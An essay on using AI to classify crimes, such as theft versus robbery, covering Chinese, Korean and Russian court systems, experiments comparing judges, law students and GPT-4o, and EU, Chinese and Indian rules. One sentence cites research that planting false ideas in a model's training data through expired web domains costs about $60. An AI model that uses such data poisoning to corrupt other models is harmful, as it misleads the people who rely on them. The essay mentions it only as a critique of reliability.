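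The platform compares sentences, not offences, but a change of offence could still trigger a warning. If the program predicts the sentence from the facts alone, and the judge decides that a supposed robbery was only theft, the program may flag the lower sentence as a deviation, even though the real difference is over the offence. If the program starts from the judge's own classification, it will compare the sentence with those for other thefts and give no warning when the classification is wrong.

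When a warning goes to the head of the court as well as the judge, it is a form of supervision and not just a reminder. Better monitoring of judges is one of the stated goals of China's "smart courts" strategy. Between December 2022 and June 2023, prosecutors at nine procuratorates also tested a system that searches criminal judgments for possible errors and for grounds on which prosecutors could challenge them.

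Since 2022, the press has repeated a stronger claim, that Chinese judges must explain in writing why they reject the AI's advice. The claim originated in coverage of a report by the information centre of the Supreme People's Court. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen relays the court's statement that AI has a role in every verdict and quotes the centre's director as saying that the system reaches the desk of every working judge.

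The claim that Chinese judges have a general duty to explain is unconfirmed and probably wrong, and later scholarship gives it little support. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, China had no nationwide regulation specifically on AI in court proceedings as of August 2025. Guidance issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2022 treats AI as an aid and preserves judges' discretion. Judges may also reject the penalties suggested by Xiao Baogong, a sentencing program. A particular court could still require written reasons under its internal rules.

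The statement about "every verdict" also looks exaggerated. Guo and Yang wrote three years later that most regions were still in the pilot phase and that the systems mainly handled simple, repetitive preparatory work. The official savings also call for caution, because the information centre was assessing its own project when it said that AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours from 2019 to 2021. Guo and Yang say that no data clearly show AI doing better than officials in decisions on detention, sentence reduction or parole. Those decisions involve predicting a person's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence on classification.

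### South Korea's roadmap

The Supreme Court of Korea adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025. Choi and Oh report that its declared tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Neither task involves classifying a crime, because a sentencing tool takes the offence as an input and a risk assessment tool predicts whether a person will reoffend.

The program would play a part in classifying crimes only if the courts also adopted Choi and Oh's separation of the legal provision from the sentence. A judge could then check which offence the program had chosen before seeing any sentence. In the phone case, this would reveal a disagreement about force that a single predicted sentence would hide.

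Their review of Korean research suggests that the courts are not yet ready to rely on such a tool. They found no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model. They want the courts to settle access to data first and to begin with simple models, using methods that estimate how much each feature of a case contributed to the prediction. Such a method might show that the word "wrenched" made the model more likely to predict robbery. The judge could then check whether the witness used the word or a police officer wrote it.

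### Russian courts

In May 2025, the chairman of Russia's Council of Judges said that 35% of Russian courts used AI, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia* (2026). Courts use it mostly for clerical work, such as transcribing hearings, registering cases and searching for legislation. Some judges, particularly in Moscow, have also used AI to draft routine documents, including sentencing templates for standard offences such as theft, and the Vologda Regional Court has reportedly used it to draft decisions. A judge has to rule out other offences and classify the crime as theft before a theft template is useful. Russian courts have upheld decisions drafted with AI as long as the judge remained responsible for the reasoning and the outcome.

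In September 2026 Igor Krasnov, the chairman of Russia's Supreme Court, announced a pilot of four large language models trained on that court's legal positions and on leading decisions. He said that applying the law is "an act of human judgement" and does not rest on probability, according to Interfax's *Russian Courts Have Begun Using Artificial Intelligence in Pilot Mode* (2026). By October there were five models, Interfax later reported. The tests had reached more than 20 regions, including Moscow, Amur and Vologda, according to The Insider's *Courts in More Than 20 Russian Regions Have Begun Trial Use of AI* (2026).

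The tasks Krasnov has named are searching and analysing case law, finding inconsistencies and errors in documents, and keeping the record of hearings. Choosing an offence is not among them, although a list of precedents can influence that choice in Russia, as it can in China. He expects the models to make court practice more uniform and judgments more predictable, but the pilot has not yet shown how often the models are right.

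The Supreme Court's longer-term plan, the "Concept for introducing AI technologies into court proceedings", comes closer to classification. Krasnov approved it in September 2026. According to *The Supreme Court Bets on Digital* (Kommersant, 2026), the software would compare a judge's draft with the Supreme Court's legal positions. *The Supreme Court Has Approved a Concept* (Podmoskovye Segodnya, 2026) adds that it would alert the judge to substantial differences from decisions in similar cases. These alerts need not be limited to sentencing, unlike the warnings in Jiangsu. A draft that classified the snatching of a phone under one article could trigger an alert if the Supreme Court had classified similar cases under another.

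Podmoskovye Segodnya reports that use of the AI's recommendations will remain voluntary, while Kommersant reports that the proposed measures against the risks of AI include requiring judges to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. These accounts seem to conflict, but both can be true if judges are free to reject a recommendation as long as they explain why. Russia would then have the same rule that journalists attributed to China in 2022. The requirement could increase a risk listed in the Concept, that judges lose independence or initiative, because a busy judge can avoid the extra writing by agreeing with the program.

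Under the targets for 2030, more than 95% of judges are to use AI regularly, and AI may produce 30–50% of draft procedural documents. Judges are to approve at least 80% of these drafts without substantial changes. The approval rate could rise because the drafts improve or because judges read them less carefully.

The Concept also aims to reduce the number of decisions that higher courts overturn, by 15–30% according to Kommersant and by 15–20% according to *More Than 95% of Judges in Russia Will Use AI as a Working Tool* (Ananyeva, 2026). The number of overturned decisions is a better test than approval of drafts, since it would include some classifications that an appeal court corrected. But if appeal judges consult the same software as trial judges, they may overturn fewer decisions without the decisions getting any better.

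Andrei Kashanin, a legal researcher at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told Kommersant that judges must not start following the AI's model of a decision instead of the circumstances of the case. He would start with minor cases under simplified procedures, where errors do less harm, and let the parties choose a judge who works without AI, at a higher price. Starting with minor cases suits criminal courts, which handle many simple thefts. Charging more for a judge who works without AI suits them badly, because defendants did not choose to be in court and should not have to pay to avoid AI.

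### Proposals for Russian prosecutors

In September 2025, Russia's Prosecutor General approved a plan for digital transformation up to 2030. Loshkarev and Mingalimova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in criminal proceedings*, propose a "smart assistant" for prosecutors to go with it. Loshkarev heads a department in the prosecutor's office of the Samara region. The assistant would include a sentencing calculator, a tool that analyses the legal positions of higher courts and another that verifies case law. The analysis tool would help most with classification, for example by finding how higher courts have treated a tug on a bag. The prosecutor would still decide, because in their view an AI has no inner conviction and cannot bear legal responsibility.

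Loshkarev and Mingalimova also asked five language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, about their own fitness to administer justice. They report that the models' answers agreed on fundamental obstacles to doing so autonomously. This is weak evidence because language models tend to reproduce opinions common in their training data. Asking a model whether it can classify a crime is also less informative than giving it cases to classify.

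Malina (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Prosecutorial Decision Before Public Prosecution in Court*, argues that AI cannot classify an act because classification requires interpreting the law. In his view, interpretation requires legal consciousness, which includes feelings about the law and a sense of its spirit. He argues that nobody can formalise these, and that a program can handle only what people can express in formal, mathematical terms. He calls AI useless and even harmful for checking the classification in an indictment.

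Malina's conclusion does not fit the test results very well, because programs that presumably have no feelings about the law still name the same charge as the court in most ordinary cases. He could reply that these programs only match patterns and do not interpret anything, and he may be right about ordinary cases. But a prosecutor who wants to catch a mistaken charge needs a program that is often correct, whether or not it interprets the law. Malina himself wants prosecutors to use language models to better ensure that decisions to send cases to court are well founded.

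### Why the judge's choice starts with the police

In Russian procedure, as Malina describes it, the prosecutor reviews the investigator's conclusions and evidence before a case goes to court, and can send the file back for more investigation. The prosecutor then approves the final charge and has to prove it at trial. An AI that influences the prosecutor's review therefore influences what the judge has to decide, even if no judge uses it.

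It also influences which facts the judge will have. Suppose an officer enters the phone case as theft, and the software prompts the officer for the evidence that a theft requires, such as who owned the phone and what it was worth. It may not prompt the officer to ask how tightly the woman was holding the phone, since that matters only for robbery. The evidence in *Martins* had the same gap. If a judge suspects robbery months later, the witness may no longer remember. If the officer had entered robbery, the software might have included the question, but perhaps with wording that encouraged the answer "very tightly".

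In China, plea bargaining makes the first classification harder to undo. According to Wu and Lin, defendants admit guilt in return for leniency in 87% of criminal cases, and prosecutors may show them the AI's predictions during the negotiation. A prosecutor might point to a forecast of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end for a guilty plea. But the forecast is based on an assumed offence. A man who honestly believed that the phone he took was his might plead guilty to robbery because the forecast frightened him, and the judge would then receive a confession that seemed to confirm the charge.

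Sharing one system between institutions can also hide errors. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, has a single platform for investigation, prosecution and trial. If such a program misclassifies a snatching as robbery, it may give the police officer, the prosecutor and the judge the same wrong classification, and each will see that the others agree. The defence lawyer has the strongest reason to object, but in Shanghai defence lawyers have no access to the 206 System and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it.

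## Why keep human discretion in classifying crimes?

Every system described so far lets a person reject the program's answer. That freedom is worth keeping only if judges use it to do something a program can't or shouldn't do. Lawyers and philosophers have offered five main arguments that they do, concerning the meaning of legal words, the ban on analogy, honest reasons, responsibility for a conviction, and cases that nobody foresaw. Some evidence about how judges actually decide poses difficulties for all five.

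### What discretion costs

Suppose two men snatch phones in the same way. One court finds that the tug counted as force and convicts the first man of robbery, while another court convicts the second only of theft. Neither court has made a mistake of law, but the first man faces a far higher maximum sentence solely because of which court heard his case.

Direct measurements of how differently judges classify crimes are hard to find, so the evidence comes from sentencing. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding on judges. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq regards the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and thinks that adding human judgement to it may well have done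 more harm than good.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges chose in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. But uniformity has limited value, because a program could treat like cases alike and still be wrong, for example by classifying every snatch as a robbery. Sentencing also differs from classification, because judges choose a sentence from a wide range but usually have only two or three options when classifying a crime. They probably disagree less often about the offence than about the sentence, but each disagreement about the offence matters more.

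Critics also complain that judges respond to factors that should not matter. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reviews studies in which more attractive defendants received milder outcomes and judges favoured their own ethnic group. In asylum cases, granting one claim made officials less likely to grant the next. None of these studies is about choosing an offence, but in the phone case the classification depends on whether the court believes the man's story about owning the phone, and it may believe him more readily if he is well-spoken and well dressed.

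### Judges, students and GPT-4o on one appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the best-known experiment, in which US federal judges decided a real criminal appeal about aiding and abetting war crimes, taken from an international tribunal. Whether helping others counts as aiding and abetting depends on how the law defines that form of liability. The task is therefore closer to classification than a bail or sentencing decision would be, although the judges were not choosing between offences.

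Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 judges 55 minutes each with the case papers, which included invented briefs on one easily understood point of law. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. An earlier decision either supported the trial court or went against it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in ways that had no legal bearing on the appeal. Law professors predicted that the earlier decision would matter more than the defendant's character.

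They were wrong. The earlier decision had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. If that means percentage points, the difference is about seven of the roughly 16 judges who saw each defendant. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Spamann and Klöhn also deliberately used a weak precedent, which a judge could reasonably give little weight.

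Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same materials to 91 students at elite US law schools and found that they behaved quite differently from 31 judges. The students followed the law and ignored the defendant's character. They also read the documents in a different pattern and wrote different kinds of reasons.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the four versions to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Like the students, it was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. To try to make it behave more like a judge, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in other runs, told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

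However, a later experiment in *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no evidence that sympathy swayed judges, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a result afterwards.

| Who decided | Case | Did the law matter? | Did sympathy matter? |
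|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or 32 federal judges | War crimes appeal | No detectable effect | Yes |
| 91 law students | War crimes appeal | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Yes | No |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | At best weakly | No evidence |

Together, the two experiments with judges give more support to the claim that law constrains judges loosely than to the claim that sympathy drives them. However, the second case was civil, and a car accident probably stirs less feeling than a war crime.

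GPT-4o is now an old model, and the evidence on newer ones comes mostly from other cases. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further test, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and occasionally made errors, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. Posner attributes this to models learning from the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges publish. Spamann and Klöhn's result fits this explanation. Their judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, so a model that learned from such opinions would learn that character does not count.

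Language models are sometimes less detached. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had them play jurors with assigned profiles in controversial criminal cases, mostly American. Their early impressions were hard to shift, and ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their verdicts. An emotional statement could help or hurt the defendant. The assigned profiles may explain some of this, because a model told to play a juror with strong political views will presumably express them. But the results suggest that GPT-4o's formalism depended partly on its role and the case papers it received. A court could not assume that a defendant's tears would have no effect on a model just because it is a program.

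### The choice that open-textured terms leave

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car, because the people who wrote it were not thinking about toys. Hart argued that they could not foresee every combination of facts, so they had not settled what they wanted in the cases they failed to foresee. They wanted a quiet park, but never decided whether quiet matters more than children's pleasure in playing there. When a child brings a toy car, someone has to decide that, because the word "vehicle" does not settle it.

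"Force" works the same way. The law punishes robbery more heavily than theft because a robber attacks a person as well as taking property. Someone has to decide whether tugging a cigarette from between two fingers is enough of an attack to deserve the heavier label. The earlier rulings on the nudged sailor and the wrenched shopping basket narrow the choice but don't settle it, because other judges made them on other facts. A program that predicts from past cases will therefore either repeat an earlier choice or make a new one based on some accident of wording, without anyone asking what the heavier label is for.

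One reply is that ordinary usage can fill the gap. If most people would call a tug "force", the court can apply the word that way without weighing anything. Language models learn from far more text than any judge will read, so they might be good tools for measuring usage. At least one American appeal judge has tried this. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and found the answer helpful, though it did not decide the case.

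At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, one speaker argued that language models fail an "ordinary reader" test because their designs involve random and arbitrary choices. She cited research in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false idea in a model's training data. Better engineering may fix some of these practical problems, but it cannot resolve disagreement over how a word is used. If 60% of people would call the tug "force" and 40% would not, a court must still decide whether 60% is enough to make someone a robber. Choosing that threshold is another value judgment, and a serious one in criminal law, where doubt favours the accused.

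A more radical reply is to accept that someone must choose but question why it should be a human. In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 draft, Volokh proposes assessing an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, regardless of how it produces them. His test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing which the program wrote. The program is good enough to decide cases if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It could draft the best argument for theft and the best for robbery, then adopt the more persuasive one. Volokh thinks the test also covers open-textured terms, since a good brief-writer has to handle vague standards as well as clear rules.

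An expert panel's view of which opinions are persuasive does cover these cases, but whoever appoints the panel then makes the value choice of how far "force" extends. Experts who think robbery should include any tug will find different opinions persuasive from experts who would limit it to real violence. This may still be an improvement, because the panel would choose once and openly, whereas judges now choose case by case. Parliament could do the same by defining the word. Hart's argument shows that the code leaves a choice that past cases do not remove, but it does not by itself show that a human judge should make that choice afresh in each trial.

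### Resemblance and the ban on analogy

A court may not convict someone because his conduct resembles a crime if the code's definition of that crime does not cover it. But many programs, from simple text classifiers to Yang and colleagues' retrieval system, classify cases by resemblance. Using such a program therefore risks convicting people on grounds the law forbids.

A program trained on the English theft cases of the time would quite possibly have misclassified the motorist who drove off without paying for his petrol as a thief. He was not guilty of theft because he became dishonest only once the petrol was his. The program could have missed that fact, which might take up only four words in a long description.

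Defenders of such programs can answer that judges compare cases all the time. In *Martins* the Court of Appeal asked how a phone held in the hand differed from a cigarette held between the fingers, and nobody accused it of forbidden analogy. The ban limits the conclusions a court may reach, not how it reasons toward them. Volokh makes the point more generally with two imaginary AI judges. Judge Hal applies rules written by programmers, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. Because "rule-following is as rule-following does," Volokh would choose Robby if readers found its opinions more faithful to the rules than Hal's.

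That argument is more persuasive about a large batch of decisions than about one defendant. Huq, who does not favour human decisions for their own sake, explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief would have been different if the screen had been another colour. A program that answers "robbery" because nine out of ten similar cases were robberies is in the owner's position, since its answer does not depend on whether this defendant used force.

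Huq accepts that the difference matters when the state holds someone responsible for a past act. He doubts that it can support a general right to a human decision, because most government uses of machine learning are predictions, such as who will miss a court date, and because a machine can also receive evidence about the individual. Neither reason does much to justify using a resemblance-based program to classify crimes. Classifying a crime means judging a past act, and giving the program facts about the individual does little good if it uses them only to find similar people.

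The argument is much weaker against a model that, like Jeong and Lee's program, works through the elements of a crime instead of looking for similar cases. In the motorist's case, such a model should check who owned the petrol when he decided not to pay.

A model that works through the elements of a crime may still rely on resemblance, for example when it decides whether a tug is "force" by recalling other tugs. Human judges do that as well, and the wording of the element at least limits how far they can go. The greater worry is that a model could settle on "theft" because the story sounds like theft, then write out a list of elements that fits. One could test for this by changing a single decisive fact, so that the motorist decides before he lifts the nozzle that he won't pay. If the answer changes with that fact but not with the colour of the car, most of the objection is answered. If it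 doesn't, the list of elements does not work as a safeguard.

### Reasons that produced the decision

A convicted defendant needs the court's reasons so that he can find any mistakes in them. Suppose a court classifies a man's crime as robbery because he pulled a phone from a tight grip. Showing on appeal that the grip was loose helps him only if the grip decided the classification. If the real cause was the word "wrenched" in a police summary, he may disprove the stated reason and still lose. Posner, quoted by the University of Chicago Law School, warns that it is not clear that the reasons language models give are "the motivations for their actual decisions". On this argument, a defendant has nothing to contest when the stated reasons did not produce the decision.

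Human judges also leave influences out of their stated reasons. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the judges' opinions did not mention the one factor that visibly affected the results. Some of those judges may not have known that it influenced them, but that would not have helped the defendant. Volokh says that people often cannot tell why they believed one witness over another, so he asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. He adds that an AI judge has no career to advance, so it would not slant a ruling to please voters or win a promotion.

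Huq instead objects that officials make many decisions without giving reasons, from evidentiary rulings to refusals to hear an appeal. English juries give none either. If defendants were owed true reasons for every classification, jury trials would have to end. Huq also argues that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which its designers supplied in advance when they chose the data and the features, and that these reasons are harder to adjust afterwards to suit a particular defendant.

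Reasons of that sort suit a fixed rule, such as the £200 limit for low-value shoplifting, but they do not explain to a defendant why the way he pulled a phone from someone's hand counted as force. The experiment shows that judges often fail to give their real reasons, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody should try. If a judge writes that a loose grip cannot amount to force, she will have to explain herself if she convicts the next defendant on a loose grip. An appeal court can hold her to her written reasons even if they were not her real ones.

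The argument also implies, perhaps to its supporters' surprise, that a program's reasons might be easier to check than a judge's. Nobody can put the same judge through the same trial again with one fact changed, but rerunning a program that way takes a few minutes. A defence lawyer who suspected that the word "wrenched" had determined the charge could replace it with "took" and see whether the charge changed. This is only possible if the defence can use the program, which defence lawyers in Shanghai cannot.

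### Someone to answer for the conviction

Many people feel that a conviction for robbery, unlike a weather forecast, needs more than accuracy because it condemns someone. On this view, someone has to answer for condemning a person, and only a being that can understand what it is doing to the defendant and live with having done it can do so. Those who hold this view conclude that a program should not convict, because it can't answer for the conviction in this way.

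Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, argued in a 2026 essay that the fear of hurting an innocent person is part of judging and should not be engineered away. A program can give a measure of its uncertainty, but jurors have to ask what sort of doubt they have, and whether it means they should talk for longer or that the evidence is too weak. She draws on the legal historian James Q. Whitman, who traces the reasonable-doubt standard to medieval Christians who were afraid to make a judgement they thought belonged to God.

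Those jurors wanted to escape responsibility, and Whitman, as Chakravarti quotes him, says that unanimity helped the twelve to "diffuse it among themselves." Human institutions, too, can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody carries much of it. Chakravarti's essay is about guilt, and classification is not always so grave. Deciding whether stolen goods were worth £190 or £210, for example, need not trouble anyone's conscience. Her point applies best where the offence expresses a moral verdict, as when a court decides whether a man acted dishonestly or used force on a woman.

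Volokh would reply that a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable because they tend to produce fair results. If a program produces fairer ones, the defendant loses nothing he should want, since a man wrongly convicted of robbery gets little comfort from knowing that the judge agonised over the decision.

Huq questions the idea that a human decision shows the defendant more respect. Many defendants stand before a judge who assesses them in minutes, in public, and may dislike them. Some might prefer an impersonal machine. An untrained defendant may also find criminal procedure as baffling as any algorithm. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener is close to an aesthetic preference, and that the next generation may not share it. He proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and auditing the whole system instead of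 having humans review each case. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions worse. But those studies concern predictions of reoffending, which can be checked against later events, unlike a judgment about whether a tug was force.

Huq argues against a general right to a human decision that would cover welfare, hiring and bail, but the limits he places on his argument matter more for classifying crimes than his conclusion does. He confines machine decisions to high-volume tasks with enough past data to make predictions, which he says excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial. He accepts that a person could legitimately object to a machine deciding a question of normative reasoning, and that machines may be ill-suited to allocating blame. He also thinks that the right to a jury trial in the United States would probably bar a machine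 from deciding facts about guilt. Someone could therefore accept his argument about welfare, hiring and bail and still want a human to decide whether a defendant is a robber.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) add in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that evidence of bad human decisions is not enough to show that machines should decide instead. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that the usual comparison between humans and machines leaves out. This is right, but it leaves open how much those considerations should weigh against a lower error rate.

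Answerability matters most in cases that could go either way, where greater accuracy is of little use. In *Martins* a jury could properly have chosen theft or robbery, so a more accurate program would not have helped. Posner said of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People can demand that a judge defend a choice, criticise her for it and, in some systems, remove her. This argument for human discretion depends on the judge having made the choice herself, so it does not support an arrangement in which a judge in Suzhou is formally answerable for a drafted judgment she confirmed without thinking about the offence.

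### New conduct and unjust results

The remaining argument is that criminal codes become outdated, so the law needs human discretion to keep up. People find new ways to do harm, and old provisions sometimes apply to people nobody meant to punish. A judge can notice that a case is unlike earlier ones, or that the usual answer would be unjust, and respond. A program trained on past judgments will tend to give the usual answer.

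Half of this argument is weak in criminal law, because a judge must acquit when no provision covers harmful new conduct, and leave the gap to the legislature, as happened with the motorist. The judge has more freedom when an old word might fairly cover a new thing, for example when deciding whether a valuable item in an online game is "property". Otherwise the argument mainly helps defendants, when a judge refuses to classify a minor act as a serious crime. Mr Justice Mitting did this when he reduced the snatching of the cigarette from robbery to theft.

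It can be hard to tell whether a judge is responding to injustice or to a likeable defendant, perhaps even for the judge. The judges in the war crimes experiment may have believed that they were doing justice. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* suggests, generously, that experienced judges depart from strict rules because they have learned when the rules give bad results. This suggestion comes from its summary of Posner and Saran (2025), which Posner and Saran had the language model Claude draft and then lightly edited. Posner asked his audience in 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If judges are better at judging than students, as his question implies, GPT-4o's resemblance to students counts against it.

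But the experiment can't show that experience made the judges wiser. Experience may have taught them when a rule gives a bad result, or that few people check their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn designed the defendant's traits to be legally irrelevant, so the judges who responded to them made a legal error. A defendant's remorse or hard life may properly count in sentencing, but almost never in classification. A program that ignored whether a defendant was pleasant would be doing what every judge swears to do, because pleasantness has no bearing on whether he used force.

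Following precedent strictly is less clearly a merit than ignoring sympathy. A good lawyer gives a weak precedent less weight than a strong one. GPT-4o responded strongly to a precedent that the experiment's designers called weak, so it may have given that precedent too much weight. This matters more in civil-law countries, where the code is the main source of law and earlier decisions generally have less authority. A Ukrainian judge who followed similar cases against the wording of the code would be making a mistake, and a consistent program could repeat that mistake across the country. Classification requires strictness about the elements of a crime and some independence from past results.

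The remaining argument for human discretion is mercy. Volokh thinks his test could include it, because the panel could ask which opinions are most compassionate as well as which are most legally correct. Posner and Saran's failed prompts suggest that an instruction alone wouldn't make a model merciful, at least with GPT-4o. Volokh concedes in a footnote that if software can't apply vague standards well, it should only draft for a human who can. Huq thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right to a human judge, because nobody is entitled to it and American criminal courts already show little of it.

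Prosecutors and judges also have better ways to show mercy than choosing a lesser offence. A prosecutor can drop the case, and a judge can often pass a light sentence, even for robbery. Calling a robbery "theft" out of pity misdescribes what happened and conceals the mercy. The exception is a system with high mandatory minimum sentences, where the choice of offence may mean years in prison and a judge who thinks the result unjust has no other way to avoid it.

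## What does the law allow an AI to do in classifying a crime?

Most of the rules that governments and courts have written so far allow a program to suggest an offence to a judge but not to convict anyone. In the European Union, detailed duties for such programs will apply from December 2027. Some Indian courts have gone further and told their judges not to use AI at all in deciding cases. All these rules distinguish between helping a judge and deciding for her, but they give little guidance on how much of the work she must do herself.

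### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, binds companies and public bodies in every member state, including courts. It does not ban AI from the courtroom, but it places duties on those who build or use systems for the purposes Annex III lists as "high-risk". Point 8(a) of the annex covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Classifying a crime means applying the law to facts, so the list includes a program that reads the file in the phone case and suggests "robbery" to the judge.

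Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. Complaix's *Annex III explained*, a compliance guide, summarises the four ways to qualify. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier decides whether its own product qualifies and must document its reasoning.

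An AI that suggests "robbery" fits none of these exceptions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes the European Commission's example of a system that analyses the facts, identifies the relevant law and suggests how it applies. That system cannot use any exception, because it influences the decision. The table applies the Commission's examples to the phone case and shows that small changes in design lead to different answers.

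| What the program does | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Reads the facts and suggests "robbery" | Yes |
| Drafts the judgment, including the offence | Yes |
| Finds similar cases from the facts and prepares text based on their outcomes | Yes |
| Searches a database when the judge types "robbery" | No |
| Sorts incoming files into broad types | No |
| Checks the judge's finished draft and points out that it does not mention the identical phone | No, if it does not suggest how to resolve the point |

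The exception for sorting files by type could become a loophole. The Commission's examples of types are contract and inheritance cases. Labelling an incoming criminal file "robbery" is also sorting, but it classifies the crime. The Commission refuses the exception to programs that recommend whether a case is admissible, because that comes too close to the final decision. The same reasoning should apply to programs that label the offence.

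Deviation warnings are harder to categorize. A program would probably qualify as detecting a pattern if it analyses a court's past judgments and finds that the court classifies more snatchings as robbery than neighbouring courts do. A warning that reaches the judge while she is still drafting probably would not qualify, because it is meant to influence her.

These examples are the Commission's reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) were still a draft in May, although Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines with practical examples.

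The Act may also fail to cover charging, the stage at which a program has the most influence. Article 3 counts bodies that prosecute crimes as law enforcement authorities, which have their own entry in Annex III. That entry includes tools for assessing the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending, but not tools for choosing a charge. Point 8(a) covers judicial authorities, a term that includes prosecutors in some areas of EU law but not in others. The high-risk duties might therefore not apply if the program suggests "robbery" to the prosecutor rather than the judge.

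Where they do apply, Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking), and disregard or reverse its answer. In the phone case, the supplier might have to tell the judge that the program often confuses snatching with robbery, and give her an easy way to reject its suggestion.

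This duty mostly concerns design. It ensures that a judge can reject a suggestion of "robbery", and Article 26 adds that the court must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court could meet both requirements and still have a judge who accepts every suggestion after a glance. The next section examines whether such oversight works in practice.

Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, states more directly that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves. "Human-driven" is also vague enough to cover both a judge who works through the elements of robbery and one who only confirms the AI's classification.

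None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For systems listed in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, courts in the EU can use a program that suggests offences without meeting these duties, although fair-trial and data-protection law already apply.

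### China and India

China's main text is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which is a policy for the country's courts, not legislation. Article 5 bars AI from deciding in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time.

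The same document encourages courts to build tools that recommend laws and similar cases, help draft documents and warn of deviations in judgments. Article 5 allows the results to serve "judicial supervision and management" as well as adjudication. A judge is free to reject the program's answer, but her superiors may be able to see that she did. Article 6 lets the relevant authorities inspect the systems and requires a plain explanation of the systems' limits. It does not expressly give a defendant the right to see what the program suggested in his case.

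India may soon have stricter national rules. The Supreme Court of India published a draft of its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* in June 2026, with comments open until 15 July. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* calls it the country's first attempt at a binding national framework. The draft is not yet binding, and a final version would take effect only when the Chief Justice of India, or of a particular High Court, announced a date.

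Regulation 4 would leave questions of law, fact and justice exclusively to judicial officers. The draft defines an "adjudicatory function" as one that directly involves applying law to facts to determine someone's rights or liabilities, which includes deciding between theft and robbery. According to IAS Gyan's *Supreme Court Draft AI Rules 2026 Explained*, the draft bans AI from performing such functions. But regulation 8 treats any AI output used in court as advisory, so the draft seems to let a program suggest an offence but not choose one. If a busy judge adopts nearly every suggestion, it becomes hard to tell whether the program is suggesting or choosing.

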